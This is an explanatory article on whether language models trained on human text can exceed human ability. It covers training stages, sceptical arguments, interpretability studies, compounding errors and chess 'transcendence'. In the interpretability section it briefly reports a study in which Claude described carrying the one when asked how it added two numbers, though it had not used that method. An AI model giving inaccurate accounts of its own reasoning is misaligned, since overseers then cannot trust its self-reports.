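# The limits of statistical learning and human data as a route to general intelligence

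## How language models are trained, and the argument that human data limits them

A large language model is a computer program trained to predict text using a very large body of writing, most of it by people. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Several of the companies that build them aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person across most intellectual work, and beyond that at superintelligence. Sceptics doubt that this approach will succeed, arguing that a model that learns from human writing can recombine what people have written but cannot go beyond it. They therefore regard superhuman general intelligence as speculation. The dispute depends partly on how developers train models, and their methods have changed a good deal since the sceptical argument took shape.

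### Tokens and prediction

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words are usually one token each, and rare ones split into several. Given a sequence, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) discusses the phrase "The capital city of the Netherlands is". A competent model puts a high probability on "Amsterdam" as the next word. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

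The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers that start out random. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. This reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token.

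### The training stages

Most companies publish little about how they train their models. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. The report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the stages in order: pretraining, a shorter "midtraining", an extension to longer documents, fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

Pretraining uses by far the most data of these stages. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, it took 5.93 trillion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Midtraining and the long-document stage added 150 billion, and all later stages together added 45 billion, less than 1% of the total. The text is mostly human work, such as web pages and computer code. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or continue with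 a list of similar questions.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to follow instructions. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as training the model on prompts paired with good responses, using the same next-token loss as before. The model is still imitating text, but the text now consists of helpful answers. People can write these responses, but models now write many of them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 developers used about 4.9 million processor-hours on a supercomputer to generate synthetic data, meaning data that a model produces, for fine-tuning and the later stages.

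The next stage uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. This stage originally relied on human judgement, but developers can replace much of it. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a set of principles, the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, and a model replaces the raters in choosing between answers.

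Preference training changes a model's manner more reliably than its ability. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, a summer 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, reports that GPT-4's base model scored 90% on a school microeconomics exam and the version trained with RLHF scored 77%, though the two did about equally well across a wide range of tests. Van Dijk and colleagues left this kind of training out of their 2023 analysis because most capabilities seemed to come from pretraining.

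That simplification is harder to defend for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with a fixed rule. The model attempts a problem many times, for instance in mathematics or programming. A program checks each attempt, and training then makes the successful kinds more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* found that in the Olmo 3 project, generating the attempts took more time and energy than updating the model. The Olmo 3 developers also threw out problems that the model already solved too often to learn from. People may still write the problems, and they design the checks, but the model produces the attempts, and an answer that passes the check is rewarded whether or not any person would have reached it that way.

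Developers can also improve results after training. A model may write out its intermediate reasoning in a long chain of thought before it answers, or produce several answers and select among them. This takes extra computation each time the model is used, but it needs no new human data and does not change the parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the practice is widespread among developers and that AI tools are a routine source of synthetic training data.

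The phrase "trained on human data" describes pretraining well, but it only partly describes fine-tuning and preference training. It applies to the reward stage only in the sense that people choose the problems and the tests.

### What AGI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) have no agreed definitions, and the choice of definition affects the answer to the sceptics. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI has to beat large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. In the report's example, an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth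 of the time.

The definition uses a fixed date because better tools make people more capable. With no limit on tools, the experts could build an ASI and give it the problem, so nothing would ever count as superhuman. The definition also excludes AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, because it is superhuman in only one domain.

Other definitions of superintelligence set different standards. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a common view of imminent superintelligence in which the systems far exceed the most capable individual humans at virtually every cognitive task. This description does not require them to outperform whole organisations. Genewein and colleagues also mention a lower standard, expert level across a broad set of tasks but no higher, which they place between their AGI and their ASI. They also consider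 a stricter one, under which a system counts as ASI only if adding a large group of people to it makes no difference to its performance.

Suppose a model could match the best human specialist in every field but surpass none of them. It would have broader expertise than anyone alive, since no one is both a leading chemist and a leading tax lawyer. It would easily be an AGI in DeepMind's sense, but it would fall short of the superintelligence that Williams describes. A limit at the level of the best human data would therefore not prevent AGI, and a sceptic who relies on that limit is arguing about superintelligence. Speed and copying complicate even that argument, because a developer can run many copies of a human-level system faster than any person works.

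### The sceptical argument

Different critics supply different parts of the argument, and few would sign all of it. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. A language model only predicts the next token.
2. People made the data it learns from, so human ability caps its ability.
3. The data omit private thoughts, the ones people never wrote down.
4. The model fails outside its training distribution, the range of cases from which its data come.
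5. Superhuman general intelligence by this route is therefore speculative.

The premises are separate claims, though readers often accept or reject them together. The 2023 article *Symbols and grounding in large language models* separates some of them. It puts poor performance outside the training distribution and weak logical reasoning under one heading, and the lack of any contact with the physical and social world under another.

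Whether a language model only predicts and whether human data limits it are separate questions. After RLHF has trained a model to give answers that raters like, it no longer only predicts in a straightforward sense. Its abilities might still be limited to a human level, since the raters are human; The New Atlantis asks how useful human preferences can be for training a system smarter than the average human. But even a model that only predicts the work of many people might combine their separate strengths and do better than any one of them.

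People never wrote down many of their thoughts, so the written record has enormous gaps. Even a complete record could limit models to human ability, because all of it would come from humans. A system that searches for solutions and checks them may not need the missing thoughts anyway, just as a student can find a proof without seeing the notes of whoever found it first.

Failing on unfamiliar cases and being unable to surpass humans are separate limits, and a system can have one without the other. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but is of no use for anything else. Another system might handle new situations as well as a sensible adult but no better.

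The four premises also differ in importance. A cap at human ability would by itself rule out superhuman performance, and an inability to handle anything new would by itself rule out generality. The claims about prediction and private thoughts are mainly reasons to believe in one of those two limits. Refuting the claim that models only predict, as their defenders often try to do, therefore settles little, because the limits could exist for some other reason. Even if all four premises were false, that would remove only one argument against superintelligence, which might still be far off because the engineering would remain to be done.

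### From the octopus to "fossilized" text

In the best-known precursor to this argument, *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) distinguish form, the observable marks or sounds of language, from meaning, which links form to something outside language. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding is recovering i from e. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. Because such a system is trained on expressions without the intentions behind them, they conclude that it cannot learn the relation between the two.

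Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. But when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus can only offer the sort of praise B used to give, because it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to send. GPT-2, a language model of the time, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear problem.

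Bender and Koller argue that more text would not help, since the octopus can already listen for as long as it likes. But they allow an exception, which has become more important since. In a second thought experiment, they imagine a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing any program run, and must then execute a program. Colleagues objected that this code includes unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner able to interpret those tests could conceivably learn what Java means. A training stage that runs a model's programs and rewards the ones that work provides this kind of link between code and its output directly. By Bender and Koller's own definition, their argument no longer covers a model trained this way.

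Critics also attacked the premise. *The Singleton Fallacy*, a 2021 reply, argues that learning from language already is learning about the world, because people use language to store facts and experiences. The octopus thought experiment has not been a good guide to what real chatbots cannot do. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, cites work in which a model passed the Turing test, where a judge tries to tell machine from human through conversation. This does not quite refute Bender and Koller, because they predicted only that a system trained on form alone would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and chatbots have had further training.

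Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" a year after the octopus thought experiment, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mostly about social harms such as the biases that models absorb from web text. They defined a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine, with no reference to meaning. They added that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". This resembles the premise about private thoughts but differs from it, because they think the model would lack the experience of communicating however much people had written down.

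Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, brought the argument closer to its present form. The New Atlantis quotes a 2023 paper in which he wrote that the models "operate over 'fossilized' outputs of human language" and cannot understand because they lack generative world models. *A Sentence is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Leivada, Marcus and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which people and models were given sentences with digits in place of some letters, as in "l4ngu4ge". People read them easily, while the models of the day struggled. The paper concludes that larger models alone would not supply the missing abilities. The concern had shifted from what a model means by its words to what it can do, which can be tested as models change.

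Some commentators have since made concessions. In *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (The Straits Times, October 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke judged the models "far more grounded than critics expected", though she still saw limits in language as a path to intelligence. Others still defend the conclusion, including Newport (2026), who writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, or whether they are possible, and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough.

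## What a model must learn to predict human text

The first premise of the sceptical argument, that a language model only predicts the next token, accurately describes pretraining but doesn't specify how much a program must be able to do to predict well. Word frequencies alone predict human text poorly. A program that has also learned arithmetic, chemistry and the habits of novelists will make better predictions, and the training objective measures the improvement.

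### The cross-entropy loss

Take some stretch of text as the context. Write p(x) for the probability that human text continues from there with the token x, and q(x) for the probability that the model gives to x. The model's expected cross-entropy loss at that point, in bits, is

L = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) splits this into two terms:

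L = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x))

The first term is the entropy of the text. It measures how uncertain the continuation is to a reader who knows the true probabilities, and training cannot reduce it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree on every token.

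If half of all writers continue a certain sentence with "yes" and half with "no", the entropy of the next word is 1 bit. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has an average loss of exactly 1 bit. A model that gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10% has an average loss of about 1.74 bits, and the extra 0.74 is its divergence from the writers' distribution.

Suppose the text reads "17 × 24 =". Writers almost always continue with 408, so the entropy is close to zero. A model that has learned only that the answer has three digits, and assigns equal probability to all 900 candidates, has a loss of log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits. A model that can multiply has a loss close to zero. Nearly all of the first model's loss is therefore divergence, which training can in principle remove.

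Whether a model learns to multiply depends on how often predicting its training text requires it. If one token in a million does, learning to multiply lowers the average loss by about 0.00001 bits per token. The model would gain as much by improving its predictions by a thousandth of a bit on tokens that make up 1% of the text, such as a common punctuation mark. The pressure to learn a rare skill is therefore weak, and it competes with many small improvements in predicting ordinary prose. But it doesn't vanish, because at that rate the pretraining text of the smaller Olmo 3 model would include nearly six million multiplications.

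Partial skill also lowers the loss. A number ending in 7 times a number ending in 4 gives a product ending in 8. A model that has learned only this rule has 90 three-digit candidates left, and its loss is 6.5 bits. If it has also learned to place the answer between 400 and 449, five candidates remain and the loss falls to 2.3 bits. Neither rule amounts to multiplication, yet each reduces the loss. Training can therefore produce a collection of rough rules that covers most of the cases in the data, and the loss does not guarantee that the general method will ever replace them.

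### Predictors and imitators

The second premise, that human ability caps the model's ability because people made the data, depends on treating prediction as a form of imitation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that prediction and imitation are different tasks. Putting a high probability on what a particular person wrote next can be much harder than producing text that could pass as a person's.

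Yudkowsky argues that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than whoever or whatever generated the text. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "10403, 101, 103". The person who wrote the line picked two primes and multiplied them, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a model to factor products of large primes. A list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from, presents the same difficulty. A hash is a code that a computer can easily derive from a text but cannot feasibly turn back into it, so anyone can write such a list, but predicting it requires breaking the code.

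His other examples are closer to what people read. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, and a news story records events that perhaps no one was clever enough to foresee. Writers also make mistakes, and a model can predict those mistakes without being prone to them, just as an actress can play a fool without being one. People may spend hours or days on a text, whereas the model has to predict each token in one pass through its layers.

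The 2026 newsletter essay *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses an example it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. In the example, doctors write case histories of patients with a disease none of them understands. They note only that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A crude model predicts "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To predict the notes accurately, including which medicine helps, a model would need something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors never had.

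One objection is that even a perfect predictor of human text would answer a question as a human would, whatever abilities it had acquired in order to predict people. If a user asks for the design of a machine that nobody knows how to build, the most likely continuation is some person's bad design or an admission of ignorance.

This is correct for questions that no human writer can answer. It fails for the examples of the primes, the experiments and the patients, because the writer had learned something by measuring, waiting or luck that the context leaves out. Given only the methods section of a paper, a perfect predictor would assign the right probabilities to the results, which no human reader of the same pages could do. Predicting what people would write is therefore a looser limit than matching what people could work out from the same information. It is still a limit, and a developer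 who wants answers beyond it must find a way to use the model's abilities other than asking what a person would write next. Later training may provide one, since it rewards good answers rather than likely ones.

### What the optimum requires and what training reaches

The argument about primes and hashes concerns a perfect predictor, which does not exist. Splitting the loss into entropy and divergence ignores how much computation a prediction requires. The factors of a product follow from the product with certainty, so their entropy is zero however large the primes are. The formula therefore counts a model's failure to factor them as divergence, meaning something the model has yet to learn. Some of this divergence will remain in any practical model.

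In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader objected that the lowest possible loss reveals little about the loss a real system achieves, which depends more on the system's design and limits. Another replied that the essay only needs to claim that a model with roughly human abilities would still lower its loss by getting better at inference, so the objective still rewards improvement beyond that point. A third commenter noted that the same is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he meant.

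The comparison with pi limits the claim, since nobody expects a program to become a general intelligence just by calculating digits forever. Unlike the digits of pi, text covers nearly everything people do, so a better predictor has to improve in many subjects at once. But the claim about slope refutes only the strict form of the sceptic's premise, that the human origin of the data itself sets a ceiling. A model could still stall at or below human level because it has too few parameters, too little computation per token or too few examples of a particular skill.

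Some versions of the argument assume that an actual model can do whatever an optimal predictor could. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, imagines an interview in which a physics student questions a professor, who thinks in silence and then replies. It argues that if an AI can predict a novel answer the first time it appears, it must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. This is true almost by definition, but whether an actual model can predict such an answer is disputed. Most tokens in the professor's reply are grammar, standard vocabulary and polite hedging, and a model can predict those well and achieve a respectable loss while getting the physics wrong.

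Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" confuses the objective it was trained on with the mechanism it uses. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Alexander also draws on predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience which holds that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. If the theory is right, people also acquired much of what they know through prediction, but we don't conclude from this that predicting is all they do.

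Alexander illustrates what such training can produce with a study of line breaks. Some documents break lines at a fixed width, so predicting the next token involves judging whether the next word will fit, and the model must do this from tokens alone. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, does it. The model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve in a space of a few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues compare this representation to the "place cells" that animals use to track their location. Other parts of the network then twist the curve so that the model can compare the count with the line width.

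Selection for reproduction produced both human mathematicians and jellyfish. The analogy with evolution therefore counts against the sceptic's inference that a simple training objective can produce only simple abilities, but it doesn't show that such an objective will produce sophisticated ones. Experiments are needed to determine what a particular training run has produced.

### What researchers find inside the models

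Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the internal computations of a neural network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, described a widening gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The evidence on what models learn from prediction therefore comes from studies of small models in artificial worlds where researchers know the right answer, and of selected computations in large models.

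The best-known small world is Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained probes, simple programs that try to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, and recovered the state of the board. When they altered this internal representation of the board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. This second result matters more, because a probe may pick up information that the network contains but never uses. However, a 2024 analysis described Othello-GPT's computations as a bag of heuristics rather than a single procedure for updating the board.

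Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They reasoned that if a model has learned how a world works, it should draw on that knowledge when it learns a new task from a few examples. Their main case was planetary motion. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, F = G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. His law applied to far more than orbits.

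Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict each next position. It predicted positions almost perfectly in solar systems it had never seen, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is an exact fit. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force on a planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find which law its answers followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), so it did not depend on distance. A simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

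The force on a planet depends on its mass, which is hard to infer from the orbit if the planet is light. To keep the test fair, Vafa and colleagues included two force readings from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and got another false law.

Their Othello results suggest that such models learn only as much about the world as their training task requires. When they fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong while still getting the set of legal next moves exactly right. In pretraining, the model only had to predict a legal next move, and two different boards can allow the same moves.

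Researchers also tested whether a transformer pretrained to play legal Othello moves generalises by board position. They gave each position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model on 100 examples, and compared its answers for different sequences of moves. With 1 as a perfect score, the model scored 0.70 for giving matching answers when sequences led to the same position, and 0.62 for giving different answers when they didn't. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this standard, pretraining taught the model nothing useful about the board.

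Another table in the same paper shows the opposite result. On the task of reporting which player had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. The pretrained model also did better on two similar tasks. A likely reason is that knowing about individual squares helps a model count discs, whereas random labels only require it to treat whole positions as units. The pretrained model had evidently learned a good deal about the board, though in a form more useful for some tasks than others.

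In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, two neighbouring bins were therefore as unrelated as two random words. The model never fully learned which bins were close together, so it could hardly discover a law that depends on distance.

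Liu and colleagues gave their models continuous coordinates instead, and varied how many past positions each model received. With 100 positions, the model's internal activity encoded the measurements of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of 0.999 for the force. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is roughly 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt², where r(t) is the current position and a(t) the acceleration. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so a model that receives only two has to compute the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass.

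The Keplerian model also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points tolerates noise. Its failure to learn Newton's law was therefore not due to a defect in the training objective, which favours whatever description predicts best for the task. Kepler's ellipses describe orbits well, so it is hard to classify what a network learns as either a world model or a shortcut. The more important distinction is how far the learned structure remains useful beyond its original task, and an ellipse is useless for calculating the fall of an apple. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, however, and did not repeat the fine-tuning test that the earlier model had failed, so it remains unknown whether their Newtonian model would apply its force law to anything new.

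These were small networks trained on a single kind of data. Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt did not reveal that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training text is full of Newtonian physics. The trial was small, and the models are now well over a year old. It also tested whether they would recognise the law without being told that it applied, which is harder than applying it on request.

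Studies of large models look at specific computations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model took two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, although it also used a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Internal features for Texas, which are patterns of activity that stand for the concept, contributed to the answer. Replacing them with the features for California made the model answer "Sacramento".

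In the same paper, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model planned ahead when writing rhymed verse. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line, then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When they inserted a different planned word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. Although it was trained to predict one word at a time, the model had learned to choose a later word first. They found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined.

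To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other used what amounts to a memorised table to find that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. Together they gave 95. This resembles the collection of partial rules, each of which lowers the loss on its own. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. It had not used that method, which it had presumably learned from human explanations.

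The table is more than a set of memorised sums, because the model also uses it outside arithmetic exercises. The same feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in a list of astronomical observation times and in academic citations. In one citation, of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. Replacing the feature with another changed the predicted year to 1998. This reuse helps to explain why addition can be worth learning even though explicit sums are rare in human text.

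*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) introduced a method called the Jacobian lens. For each internal state, it estimates which words that state makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later, averaged over many contexts. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting that hung crookedly while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some of the network's middle layers and "seven" in later ones. It switched to "edly", the next token, only in the last few layers. The model was predicting the next token, as sceptics say, but it was also doing arithmetic that the token didn't depend on.

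These word-like states account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but they strongly influence what the model can report. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues split the representations of various concepts into the part the lens picks up and the remainder, then used each part to replace one concept with another. The first part brought the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When the word-like states were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In an example discussed in the article *J-Space*, an edit to these states made Claude name the wrong author, Victor Hugo, but it still continued a Spanish passage in good Spanish. Fluent continuation and deliberate reasoning seem to be partly separate inside the model, and the criticism that the model merely predicts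 text fits fluent continuation much better.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, found the evidence for a store of intermediate results convincing and reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. It also considered whether a model that completes "the capital city of the country that makes champagne" might never represent France, and might simply add a general sense of Frenchness to the idea of a capital city. If so, changing the answer directly should work about as well as changing the country. Changing the country worked significantly better in the middle layers of Claude, but on Qwen the two were comparable for some prompts.

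*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the lens with a simpler predecessor on two versions of GPT-2, a much older model. The lens performed worse at every layer of the smaller version and at 22 of 23 layers of the larger. This counts against the lens as a general-purpose tool. It is weaker evidence about whether recent models hold intermediate results, since the Texas experiment also found that models hold them, using a different technique.

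Two cautions apply to all the work on Claude. First, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their cases therefore show that such mechanisms exist, but not that they are typical. Second, the Claude models had been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so prediction alone may not explain everything inside them. The orbit and Othello models were trained only on prediction, and their results are more mixed.

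### Compounding errors

Another argument concerns what happens when a predictor writes at length. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and a prominent critic of language models as a route to human-level intelligence, has argued that their errors must compound. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never return. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

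P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of error on each token, the probability that a 1,000-token text is entirely correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. At a lower error rate, the probability still falls as the text gets longer. To get the whole text right 90% of the time, a model needs an error rate of about one in 10,000 for 1,000 tokens and about one in a million for 100,000 tokens.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends heavily on errors being independent. Suppose a model makes no errors in 98% of its answers and gets half the tokens wrong in the other 2%. Its average error rate is also 1% per token, yet 98% of its answers are perfect. Real errors tend to cluster. Most tokens follow almost automatically from the ones before, and the risk of error is concentrated at a few difficult points, such as the choice of method in a proof. A model that gets those right will usually get the rest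 right.

The assumption that the model never recovers is weaker still. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 1% at each step and, once wrong, recovers with probability 20% at each later step. In the long run it is off course 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20) of the time, or just under 5%, however long the text becomes. The formula also treats any wrong token as ruining the whole text, but a writer can correct a slip in the next sentence, and a reader who wants a working program or a correct number doesn't mind a false start.

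LeCun's argument identifies a real difficulty, the distribution shift between pretraining and generation. During pretraining, the model always continues text that people wrote. When it generates, the context fills up with its own output, including its mistakes. Liu and colleagues saw this effect clearly in their orbit models. A model that predicted continuous positions made a tiny error at first, but the errors compounded until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

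They largely fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the model learned to continue correctly from a slightly wrong history. A moderate amount of noise worked best. Vafa and colleagues had divided space into bins, which also limits the damage because rounding each position to its bin removes small errors. Their model's average squared error grew about 2,000-fold between one step ahead and 100 steps ahead, but at 100 steps it was still about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet had stayed where it was.

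Several things help keep a language model's errors from compounding. Its tokens are discrete, human text contains plenty of second thoughts and corrections to learn from, and reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, including the mistakes. A developer can also make the model favour its likeliest tokens so that it makes fewer mistakes. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* judged that a week with Claude Fable 5, a model available in mid-2026, would get more software written than a week with a full-time junior developer. That is one user's impression, but a model with a 1% chance of an unrecoverable error at each token would write a correct 5,000-token program only about once in 10²² attempts, too rarely for anyone to find it useful.

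## How a model can outperform the people who wrote its training data

The sceptic's second premise is that a model that learns by copying people should do no better than the people it copies. Chess is a convenient test of this, because every player has a rating and a program can earn one in the same way.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave a formal definition of what the premise rules out. Suppose that k experts produce the training data, and that expert i, in a situation x, gives the answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x). Each answer earns some reward, and R(f) is the average reward for answering test questions as f does. A model f̂ trained on all the experts' answers achieves transcendence if

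R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

The model therefore has to beat the best of the experts and not merely the average one.

Exact imitation cannot do this if every expert answers every kind of question equally often. In that case, the model with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities, so its reward is the average of their rewards:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

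A model that perfectly imitates people, picking its answers in the same proportions as they do, cannot outperform the best of them on average, because its expected score is an average of theirs. For a model to do better, either its developer must change how it picks answers, or the experts it learns from must write about different subjects.

### Low-temperature sampling

The usual rule for picking a token from the model's probabilities has a setting called the temperature, τ, which converts each probability p(y) into

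p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(z)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the options z. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the likeliest options, and as τ approaches zero the program always picks the likeliest one.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a chess position, and 15% choose each of four worse moves. A model that has learned these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1, 64% at 0.5, about 93% at 0.25, and close to 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The learned proportions are the same at every temperature. Most of the players chose a wrong move, but their errors were spread across four moves, so the best move was still the most common. Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts, although a move needs only more votes than any other to win.

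Now suppose half the players fall for the same blunder, 40% find the best move and 10% play something else. At temperature 1 the model blunders half the time, as the players do. Near temperature zero it almost always blunders, so it does worse than a faithful copy of the players.

A model can beat the average player by choosing the best move in one position, but transcendence requires beating the best player over many positions. This is possible because good players also make mistakes, and they make them in different places. For example, if two experts each find the right answer 40% of the time and otherwise each repeat a different mistake, the average of the two gives 40% to the right answer and 30% to each mistake. The right answer is then the most common one, even though each expert finds it less than half the time.

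In 2025, a crowd on Chess.com drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, by voting on each move (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). On move five, 35% of the voters chose a move that would have lost a piece, and it fell only 700 votes short of being played. The votes were far from independent, since five coaches advised the crowd and its members posted more than 30,000 forum comments. Earlier crowds had lost to Garry Kasparov in 1999 and Viswanathan Anand in 2024 (LatestLY), so the draw is only weak evidence that voting improves play.

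### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with games from Lichess, a free chess website whose database for the period held about a billion games. They trained small transformers called ChessFormer, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The models received the moves and the result but no rules, no picture of the board and no player ratings. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and another up to 1500, which is about average.

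To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, set to three levels whose strength they had measured on Lichess. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500, and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Both clearly surpassed every player in their data. By the standard rating formula, a player with a 450-point lead should take about 93% of the points in a match. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 only reached the level of those players.

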